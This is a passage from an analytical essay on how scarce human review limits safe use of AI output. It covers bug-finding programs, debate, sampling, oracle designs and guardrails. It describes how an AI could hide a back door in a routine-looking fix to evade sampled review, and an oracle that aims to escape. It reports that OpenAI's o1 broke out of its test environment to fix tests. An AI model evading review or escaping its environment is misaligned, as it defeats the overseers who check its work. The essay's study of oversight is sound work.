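If all seven researchers spent two days on each project, they spent 6.8 hours per report. Even this higher estimate totals 672 hours, or at most about 20 minutes per raw finding if there were 2,000 findings. The researchers can hardly have investigated each one carefully in that time, so the earlier steps must have removed most of them.

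The pilot shares its name with MDASH ("multi-model agentic scanning harness"), a scanning system that Microsoft had introduced in May. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026), "auditor" agents in that system flag suspicious code and "debater" agents try to refute them. Software groups findings that describe the same flaw, and further agents try to prove that each flaw exists. Microsoft uses different models for different roles and considers a finding more credible when the debater can't refute it. In one test, on a private driver with 21 planted flaws, all known in advance, the system found all 21 and raised no false alarms. But iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft didn't publish a false positive rate for real code, or say how many candidates it had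 started with before arriving at the 16 Windows flaws it fixed.

An ImageMagick maintainer in the November pilot said that understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, the 99 reports would have taken the six projects 50 to 99 hours, while 2,000 raw findings would have taken 1,000 to 2,000. A filter that takes Microsoft a few hundred hours and saves volunteers many more is worthwhile. Filtering does not speed up the fixing itself, however. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on the maintainers' limited time.

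OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits began a larger program in June. Trail of Bits says in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that it cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers. In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, filed 51 public issues and submitted 64 pull requests, 37 of which maintainers had merged by the time of the announcement. One group of maintainers fixed eight privately reported flaws within hours.

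OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one of the program's pipelines, which takes a known vulnerability from the public record, extracts the pattern behind it and has agents search other projects for the same mistake. Each candidate then goes through an initial check, two AI judges looking for false positives, a check for duplicates and a final decision on whether to report it. Even then, Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it, reproducing the evidence, comparing it with the project's documentation and correcting the severity. OpenAI said the value of this step "cannot be understated" (presumably meaning "overstated") because its models still produced many false positives.

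Each project gets one engineer for a full week. According to the undated running totals in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, the program had covered 72 codebases, reported 2,055 issues and written 679 patches, of which maintainers had merged 472. At 40 hours a week:

engineer hours = 72 × 40 = 2,880

hours per reported issue = 2,880 ÷ 2,055 ≈ 1.4

hours per merged patch = 2,880 ÷ 472 ≈ 6.1

The true number of hours is higher, because more than one engineer worked on each project in the first week and the maintainers' own hours aren't counted. Still, the estimate is surprisingly low given that it covers finding the flaws as well as checking them. A week of work for each of the 680 projects that have received Anthropic's reports would take 27,200 hours, or about 15 people working for a year. An AI company could afford many times that if it could find the people. But 1,376 of the 2,055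 issues, or two-thirds, were still waiting for a patch, even with professional engineers helping to write patches.

According to Trail of Bits, removing duplicates is the easiest task to automate, and simple AI tools do it well if they compare the affected lines of code. Filtering false positives and correcting severity ratings are harder, and without guidance the models tend to rate everything critical. Project-specific documentation helped most. The security documentation of pyca, a widely used set of Python encryption tools, was "dramatically effective" at cutting false positives, and files listing which documents AI models should consult gave the most consistent results.

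In the earlier cases, outside firms confirmed 94% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, so a perfect filter for real bugs would have saved them only 6% of their checks. The curl project accepted 11% of its 45 findings as vulnerabilities, so a filter that perfectly applied curl's standard could have removed the other 89%. The second filter would save far more work, but someone who knows curl has to write the standard down. Like formally stating a theorem, this takes expert time once, and the standard can then be applied to every later report until the project changes what it promises.

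### AI help with judgment

An AI system can also help the reviewer by listing possible faults, collecting evidence, or proposing a verdict. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that people could judge arguments they couldn't have produced.

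Early results were mixed. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models that had read a story debated questions about it in front of people who hadn't. Those people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The same year, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. That summary comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which also notes that debate had helped only where the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

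Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind then ran one of the more careful tests of assisted review. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, each with a trusted label for whether it was factually accurate. Their AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. Non-experts recruited online rated the same sentences, so the results may not carry over to a maintainer or a mathematician.

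| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The AI was better overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending people only those sentences therefore raised accuracy and saved a good deal of work. With about 5.5 ratings per sentence and the speeds in the study:

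people rate everything = 1,918 × 5.5 ÷ 25.2 per hour ≈ 419 hours

people rate the 280 with evidence = 280 × 5.5 ÷ 14.8 per hour ≈ 104 hours

So a quarter of the human time gave a much better result. People worked more slowly on the 280, probably because they were harder and there was more to read.

The remaining errors are more worrying for safety work. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 of the 1,918 verdicts were wrong. About 125 of those were on sentences where the AI was confident, so no person checked them, and better human judgment on the uncertain sentences can't remove them. Such errors matter little when they are small factual slips, but if a system were confidently wrong about a dangerous patch, no reviewer would see it.

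The kind of help also mattered. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, up from 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as unaided people. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84–86% when the AI was right, but people then did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. This is over-reliance, which is easy to fall into because checking an argument is tiring and the conclusion is already on the screen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the concern that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would remove the benefit of having a person there.

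Debate didn't help in this study. People who saw one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" did no better or worse than people without help, possibly because they ignored both. But each side made its case only once and couldn't reply to the other, so this was a weak test of the 2018 proposal.

The gains from assistance also faded. In a later round, practised raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% without assistance. Evidence from the AI no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them do worse. Experts start out more skilled than these raters, so they may benefit less from such help, at least until the AI is better at the task than they are.

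AI has progressed further at critiquing research papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge whether 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from AI reviewers. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human referee of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms made points that no human referee had raised.

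The comparison may somewhat favor the AI reviewers, because each could make at most five criticisms and could choose its strongest, while human referees made nearly nine on average, including small suggestions. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human referee. They often misunderstood a subfield's conventions, lost track of material across long files, or exaggerated minor issues.

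Someone has to sort the good criticisms from the bad. The scientists spent 469 hours doing this, or 9.5 minutes per criticism. At that rate, an AI review with four points would take about 40 minutes to judge, far less than the days that experts spent on each AI-written paper in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes in its introduction how the bottleneck moves from producing criticism to deciding which criticism still holds after someone has checked the evidence. If an AI reviewer alleges that test data leaked into training, for example, but the paper documents a clean separation, the allegation should be deleted. An expert who has dealt with every point on the list still doesn't know what it left out.

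Better displays can help reviewers work faster. In three user studies described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of AI agents. With the usual long log of steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. People also felt more confident, which might lead them to stop checking sooner even though they were no more accurate.

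Using a second AI system to review the first has a further weakness if both make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of patches are wrong, and an AI reviewer misses a tenth of the wrong ones. If its misses are random, 1% of all patches are wrong and get through, and a second, independent reviewer would cut this to 0.1%. But if every copy of the model overlooks the mistakes in half of the wrong patches, at least 5% of all patches are wrong and get through, however many copies review them.

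Models trained on similar data in similar ways are likely to share some blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers raised overlapping points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people, even though the three AI reviewers came from different companies. The overlap includes correct criticisms, so it doesn't measure shared mistakes, but it suggests that a panel of AI reviewers has less variety than its size implies. Checks that work differently, such as running the program or using a proof assistant, are more useful as a second opinion. This also applies when only agents review pull requests, because a model may be approving the sort of code it would have written itself.

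### Checking a sample

Random sampling can extend a few checks to an enormous number of artifacts. If a share *p* of all artifacts is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives roughly 3 ÷ *p*, the first section's rule of thumb. So it takes about 300 checks with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. At 4 hours per check, the first takes 1,200 hours and the second takes 120,000, or six years' work for the team of 20. A single error among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

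The number of checks required hardly depends on how many artifacts there are. Three hundred checks are about as informative for a million artifacts as for 10,000, so sampling, unlike the other methods, takes less reviewer time per artifact as AI labor grows.

Sampling suits work with many small errors that don't depend on one another. Suppose an AI system writes 100,000 minor code fixes, and each wrong one takes an engineer an hour to undo. Checking them all would take 400,000 hours. If a sample shows that no more than 1% are wrong, repairing the errors will take at most about 1,000 hours, so checking the rest would take far more time than it saved.

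Now suppose that 99,999 of the fixes are fine and one contains a back door that would let an attacker take over a power grid. The chance that a sample includes the bad one is simply the share of fixes in the sample:

| Fixes checked | Expert hours at 4 hours each | Chance of drawing the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,200 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 120,000 | 30% |
| 95,000 | 380,000 | 95% |

If only one fix in the batch contains a back door, experts have to check 95% of the fixes to be 95% sure of including it in their sample, which defeats the purpose of sampling. A clean sample of 300 is almost no evidence that the batch is safe. Experts who thought it 50% likely that the batch contained such a back door should now think it 49.9% likely. It is still true that fewer than 1% of the fixes are wrong, but that figure describes the average fix, and here a single fix causes the harm.

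Experts can do better if they know which kinds of fixes could cause a disaster. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 fixes touch passwords, encryption or the controls of a machine. Checking all of those and a random 300 of the others would take 9,200 hours, less than half of the team's hours for the year. It is hard to decide which fixes are risky, though, because an attacker, or an AI system trying to cause harm, would prefer to hide a back door in a fix that looked routine.

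The arithmetic also assumes that the sample is random, that the AI's output stays the same, and that reviewers recognize every error they look at. A new version of the model needs a new sample, even if the old version passed 30,000 checks. If reviewers miss 30% of the errors they look at, they need about 430 checks instead of 300 to support the same claim.

### More reviewers, and rarer errors

Organizations can ease a shortage of reviewers by adding more. CNCF asks companies to let expert employees spend more time on open-source work and to pay for professional triage, and Patch the Planet got its first engineers by taking them off other jobs. Both approaches are quick because the people already have the skills. But the supply of such people is limited, and their previous work goes undone.

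Training new people is slower. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes*, an opinion newsletter by a software engineer, claims that people learn to tell real findings from false ones over years of work on real code, and that companies are cutting those jobs. The newsletter gives no data on how long training takes, though Stenberg's difficulty in expanding curl's security team suggests much the same. Suppose a newcomer needs a year to become useful and takes up 200 hours of an experienced reviewer's time. If the team of 20 takes on five newcomers, its output falls from 5,000 checks to 4,750 in the first year and rises to 6,250 in the second. The training is worthwhile, but an AI company can double its output of artifacts far sooner.

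A large headcount doesn't guarantee a large amount of review, either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, Red Hat and its parent company, IBM, committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to a project to fix flaws in open-source software. The project had fixed just over 400 new vulnerabilities since June, or one for every 50 engineers. Most of the engineers can't have been reviewing flaws full time, and much of the work consists of adapting fixes to old versions that customers still run.

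As AI improves and makes fewer errors, new reviewers would find the remaining ones harder to catch, because people are bad at noticing things that rarely happen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after radar operators had missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported when it made an occasional double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

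Tiredness is only part of it. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, in a task modeled on airport baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When one image in ten did, they missed 16%, and at one in a hundred they missed 30%. If reviewers behaved the same way with 1,000 artifacts, the results would be:

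| Share of artifacts that are wrong | Wrong artifacts | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Better AI output still leaves fewer errors in total, but reviewers are about four times as likely to miss each remaining error when 1% of artifacts are wrong as when 50% are. If one of the ten wrong artifacts is disastrous, the reviewers have a 30% chance of missing it.

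Searching images differs from reading code, and part of the tendency to miss rare targets may come from haste. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a simpler search when people could take back their last answer, as a code reviewer usually can. However, experts show the effect in real work too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 known cancers to the normal workload of a breast-screening service, where fewer than 1% of patients have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a set where half had cancer.

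Airport screening software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A safety team could plant known faults among AI-written patches in the same way. With 100 planted faults for every 1,000 real patches, reviewers would have about 10% more to read, and the team could measure its miss rate instead of assuming one. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and reviewers who catch all of those might still miss one that an AI system designed to get past them.

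## Whether safety plans can stay in question-answer form

Better evidence, filters and sampling all let reviewers get through more AI output, but a company can usually add AI labor faster than reviewers. Eventually every reviewer is busy and the AI could still produce more. The company must then ask fewer questions, let machines do the checking, use unchecked answers, or let the AI take actions that the company checks afterwards.

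Asking fewer questions keeps all the protection that question-answer use promised, because a person who understood each answer has approved it. The price is AI labor that sits idle. To lose as little as possible, the company should pick questions by what they return for each hour of review:

value per review hour = valid share × value of a valid answer ÷ hours per check

If the same share of analyses and bug findings is valid, a research analysis that takes 80 hours to check has to be worth 16 times as much as a bug finding that takes 5 hours to justify its review time equally well. If 40% of the findings are valid but only 10% of the analyses are, it has to be worth 64 times as much. The hard part is estimating an answer's value before anyone has seen it. If a company asks the AI to rank its own answers, it lets the AI decide which ones people read.

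When machines check the answers, people need to understand the test but don't have to read the answers themselves. This keeps most of the protection if the checker is a proof assistant and an expert has read the statement being proved, but much less if the checker is another copy of the model that wrote the answer.

A company can also keep the approval step but let staff approve the AI's answers without reading them. This is question-answer use in name only, even though the AI still has no direct access to anything and the approver could in principle block its answers. In one respect it is worse than openly autonomous use, because outsiders will assume that somebody checked the answers.

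When people check an AI's autonomous work only afterward, they can't prevent its mistakes but may still be able to find and undo them. Later checks help a lot with a bad patch in a test program, which an engineer can revert in a minute, but very little with leaked medical records.

### Tools and agents

People argued about whether AI would stay in an advisory role long before there was a shortage of human reviewers. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case that it would, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore.

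Karnofsky thought such a system works in two steps. It calculates which action would do best by some measure, then either reports that action or carries it out. If the steps are separate in the code, programmers can replace the instruction to carry out the action with one to explain it. He called the result a tool. He distinguished it from an oracle, which he saw as an agent locked in a box, and argued that a tool has no motives and so no reason to trick anyone.

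His proposal also allowed less review over time. If a tool needed more data, it could output a request with reasons, and people could stop reviewing particular steps once they had proved reliable. This would save reviewers' time, but it is also a gradual route from question-answer use to autonomous use. A commenter joked about a faster route, in which the tool works out a plan for peace on earth, the user presses Enter when prompted, and two years later no people are left.

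Yudkowsky replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He thought Karnofsky had made the explaining step sound too easy. The only full explanation for a chess computer's pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people couldn't verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. He expected that after a dozen answers they had to take on faith, users would ask for plans they could understand, and that this request would cause new trouble. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

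Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software never asks for permission. A computer reallocates memory without asking, and a car changes its fuel mix without waiting for approval. Getting human advice usually takes too much effort or adds too little. He allowed that an advisory system might still turn out to be the best design. He had tried to work out exactly what people gain by approving an AI's suggestion, and admitted that he hadn't got far.

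The reviews in the earlier cases suggest, as a partial answer, that the value of a reviewer's approval depends on how much harm that reviewer would prevent by catching faults. The curl maintainers caught a recommendation that would have introduced a vulnerability. Someone who approved the recommendation without reading it would have missed the problem.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, makes the economic argument against tools most clearly. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, removing all the other delays can only double its speed, and a rival without the person will win. The person also contributes less as AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern,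 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

Gwern concluded that people will prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse, though regulation and fear of disasters might slow their adoption. Events since then mostly support him. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies build agents because their users want them. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who wants a different kind of AI, told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible".

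A safety team, unlike a trading firm, can be slower than its rivals, but it may have to keep up with the rest of its own company. Suppose checks that only people can do make up 10% of safety research and 2% of the research on making models more capable. The ceiling formula in the first section then limits AI's speedup to 10 times for safety research and 50 times for the other research. A safety team that insisted on reading everything would fall behind the systems it was supposed to make safe. Karnofsky's answer to such races was to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which protects question-answer use only if somebody can enforce it.

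Gwern's second argument is that agents are also more intelligent. A system that chooses its own experiments, data and computing time will learn more than one that has to work with whatever it is given. A clinical trial that can stop early, for example, may need only a fraction of the patients. This is an argument against a system with no agency at all, but not against question-answer use as defined here, because an agent can choose its own experiments and still hand the result to a person, as Anthropic's automated researchers did.

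Some tasks can't be done in question-answer form because human review takes too long. Suppose an intruder needs 30 minutes to copy a database. A monitoring system detects the intruder within a minute, but the engineer on call takes 15 minutes to get to a computer and 20 to understand the alert. Approval comes after 36 minutes, when the data have already been copied. A company can instead have people approve a narrow response in advance, such as disconnecting the affected machine, which an engineer can reverse in the morning. The AI then carries out only that response, without waiting for further approval.

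That works much less well if the AI can choose any response. Gwern's example of missing human control is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty program lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. The firm had left people out so that it could trade faster, and the program then ran too fast for them to step in.

A tool could also become an agent because its user follows its advice. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses every resource the user has, and the AI itself may be the most effective of these. A tool with no wish to act could therefore honestly recommend that its user let it act. Reviewers should decide separately whether to grant that permission, even if the rest of the plan is excellent.

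### Oracles with few answers

An oracle can also save reviewers' time if its design removes the reasons for checking. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two such designs under very pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it aims to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works like this:

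1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle answers, and a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. This is called an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

In symbols, the reward is:

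*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

*I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true result, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected result. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on what the oracle predicted. When people read a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 if nobody read a prediction made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy would do best to predict 10.5, because people reading that prediction would make it accurate (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. That is wrong once people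 read it, but the oracle has no incentive to influence the result. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the imagined world where the machine plans, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

This design replaces some human review with an incentive, but only for questions a machine can score. To get a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. The design would be well suited to a question like "Which of these two methods will score higher on next month's benchmark?" but not to "Is this argument for trusting the new model sound?", because no automatic system could score the answer.

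The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people already consider safe. In the simplest case, it answers yes or no. Suppose the list contains 32 research projects and experts need 8 hours to confirm that each is harmless. The review takes 256 hours before they can ask the oracle anything, but it covers every answer the oracle can give. The chosen project may still be poor. For cases like this, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested funding both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

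Asking more oracles doesn't necessarily get around the limit. A choice among 32 answers carries five bits. Two oracles could together pick one of 1,024 answers, but some combinations might be unsafe even if each half is safe. The limit is severe for safety work, because even a five-line patch contains hundreds of bits. A low-bandwidth oracle could pick the best of 32 patches, but someone else would have to write them.

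Restricted oracles are still attractive if a few excellent answers matter more than many ordinary ones. If one training method made advanced AI much safer, a company would gain more from identifying it than from 10,000 small improvements. Experts could then spend 1,000 hours on a single answer. Mathematics gives this argument some support, since Kontorovich thought one of OpenAI's proofs deserved a Fields Medal, and nobody made that claim for all 372 results.

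The idea that a few excellent answers can be enough has much less support in computer security than in research. Security work has to cover every flaw because an attacker needs only one, so a brilliant fix for one flaw doesn't make up for a thousand others left unfixed. Even in research, people have to find the excellent answer among the rest, and if they could recognize it easily, they wouldn't have had a shortage of review.

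### Bounded services and Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, defended human control of AI without asking people to approve everything. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, with no single agent needed to run them all. Each service has a bounded task, such as translating a text or developing new services.

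Drexler distinguished taking part in AI research from guiding and monitoring it, which he thought could happen outside the main research loop without slowing it down. He saw human oversight as a source of value in design work, and he thought competition gave organizations little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. But he acknowledged that competition might favor systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

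Leaving the strategic decisions to people is more realistic, given the volume of results, than requiring someone to read each one, but it protects less because people don't see most individual artifacts. Checking the benchmarks instead of the methods, as in Anthropic's August experiment, has the same advantage and weakness.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of AI, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and the other would answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists, assist research on building more capable AI safely, or act as a guardrail by estimating the danger of another AI's proposed actions.

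In July 2026 Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical argument for the safety of the part that makes predictions. The paper proposes preparing the training data to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The system would then learn what people say as a fact about people, without adopting their goals. Training would also reward it only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses a prediction.

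Their main theorem concerns the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a disaster required 20 such errors, and training produced each one by accident one time in ten. All 20 would occur together about once in 10²⁰ attempts if the errors were independent, but one time in ten if a single cause produced them all. The theorem therefore depends on its assumptions that dangerous predictors are extremely rare to begin with and that training doesn't steer toward them.

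A gap in the data could be such a common cause, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, and that conclusion may be wrong about the world. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. Bengio and colleagues state what the data preparation must achieve but don't give a finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

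The guardrail matters most for review. Before the system releases an answer or permits an action, it compares the odds of harm with the odds if it did nothing:

excess log-odds = ln(odds of harm with the action ÷ odds of harm without it)

If an action would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the odds rise about tenfold and the excess is about 2.3. The system would block the action if the threshold were 1, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 2.7. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to deploy a software patch. Software compares the patch's predicted consequences with the thresholds, then allows the patch, sends it to a person or another check, or blocks it.

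Scientist AI keeps the predictor in question-answer form, but people may not use it that way. A patch that passes the threshold goes ahead without a person approving it. People set the thresholds, examine borderline cases and decide whether to trust the predictor. This could be an excellent arrangement, and far safer than letting an agent approve its own patches, but it counts as machine checking. LawZero is already researching agents built on top of the predictor.

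### Checking what agents have done

Autonomous use lets changes merge without waiting for a person, but it doesn't reduce the work of reviewing them. Deciding whether a patch is correct takes as long after the merge as before it, and may take longer because other changes now depend on the patch. If agents make 1,000 changes a day and reviewers are ten days behind, 10,000 more changes have gone in by the time someone finds a bad one. A company saves expert hours only by leaving some changes unread, and it could do that in question-answer use too.

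Agents also give people more to check, because the steps they take toward a result can themselves cause harm. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Someone who checked only the finished work could have missed that.

Reading everything agents do would take far too long. If a group of agents exchanged 60,000 messages during one job, reading them at 30 seconds each would take 500 hours. This is a problem for question-answer use as well as autonomous use, since a person who approves only the final answers can't prevent harm agents do while producing them.

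Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around this shortage. For each task they compare the cost of automating it with a worker's wage, and the cost of checking the result with what the user is willing to spend on checks:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
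| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Cheaper AI moves tasks from the bottom row to the top one. It does nothing by itself to move them to the left. Catalini and colleagues expect many to end up in the runaway risk zone, where a company can profit from using unchecked output while other people bear most of the risk. Their measure of the damage is:

harmful output = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *v*) × *L*

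*L* is the amount of AI work, *v* is the share that people can check, and *a* is how closely the AI does what people intended. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, reviewers can check 3,000, and 95% of actions are as intended. The harmful output is the number of unintended actions that reviewers don't check, which is 5% × 70% × 10,000 = 350. If the company doubles the number of actions without adding reviewers, the checked share falls to 15%, and the harmful output rises to 5% × 85% × 20,000 = 850, about 2.4 times as much.

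In the model, a check also costs more the longer it takes to learn whether the work was good. A software crash can be reproduced in seconds, while a drug's side effects can take years to appear. Catalini and colleagues use thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, as an example of chemistry advancing faster than testing. This delay weakens the obvious reply to Yudkowsky's protein example, that a lab could make the protein and test it. The lab would soon learn whether the protein kills cancer cells, but it would take much longer to learn whether it is safe. Alignment methods may have the same problem if their failures appear only in more capable systems.

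When AI checkers share the author's blind spots, a larger share of work can count as checked while the results get worse. Catalini and colleagues also warn that automating junior jobs cuts off the supply of future experts, and that today's experts train their replacements by reviewing AI output, though that training is partly what a safety team wants.

The model is theoretical, and nobody has fitted it to data. Its most pessimistic prediction is that the share of AI work people can check falls toward zero as AI grows. This assumes that checking stays tied to human hours. The prediction fails where people can write formal statements, because one statement can cover any number of attempted proofs. It is more convincing for conceptual alignment research, which Carlsmith considers the hardest kind to evaluate. The model's remedy is to make companies liable for the harm their AI causes, giving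 them a reason to pay for checks.

### One hundred reviewers

The right choice depends a good deal on the task. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers with 1,500 hours a year each, or 150,000 hours in total, and enough AI labor to produce ten times as much as they can check. All the inputs are assumed, and each row uses all the hours:

| Task | Hours per check | Checks per year | AI output per year | Choice the task favors |
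|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug findings | 5 | 30,000 | 300,000 | Machine checks, then people for the most serious; later checks for minor fixes |
| Formal statements | 20 | 7,500 | 75,000 | Machine checks for the proofs, people for the statements |
| Research analyses | 80 | 1,875 | 18,750 | Fewer questions |

An unread bug finding does no harm by itself, but the flaw stays open. If software can apply the project's written security policy and discard 80% of the findings as trivial, 60,000 are left. That is still two years' work, so the reviewers would review the more serious half. Agents could fix the trivial bugs on their own where tests are good and engineers can easily undo a change, with people checking a sample. This is probably the best case for autonomous use of AI in safety work. Agents should not make these autonomous fixes in code that handles passwords or controls machinery.

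For formal statements, it matters whether experts review them before or after the AI tries to prove them. If experts read 7,500 statements first and the AI then proves 10% of them, they end the year with 750 theorems. If the AI attempts all 75,000 first and proves 10%, experts can spend all their time on the 7,500 that have proofs. Many of those will have been easy to prove because they were badly stated. Only 13 of the 63 correct answers to Erdős's problems answered the intended question. At that rate, about 1,550 of the 7,500 theorems would be useful, which is still about twice the 750 from reviewing first. But the experts would have to read more suspiciously, because the search would have picked out statements with loopholes.

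The company has little choice but to request fewer research analyses, because machines can rerun the code and check the data but can't reliably tell whether an experiment bears on the safety question. A wrong conclusion could also lead the company to release an unsafe system, and a later check might come too late. Reviewers could use the same 150,000 hours to give 1,000 analyses a normal 80-hour check and spend another 1,000 hours on each of the 70 that matter most. The company would then base its safety decisions on those 70, out of the 18,750 analyses the AI could have written.
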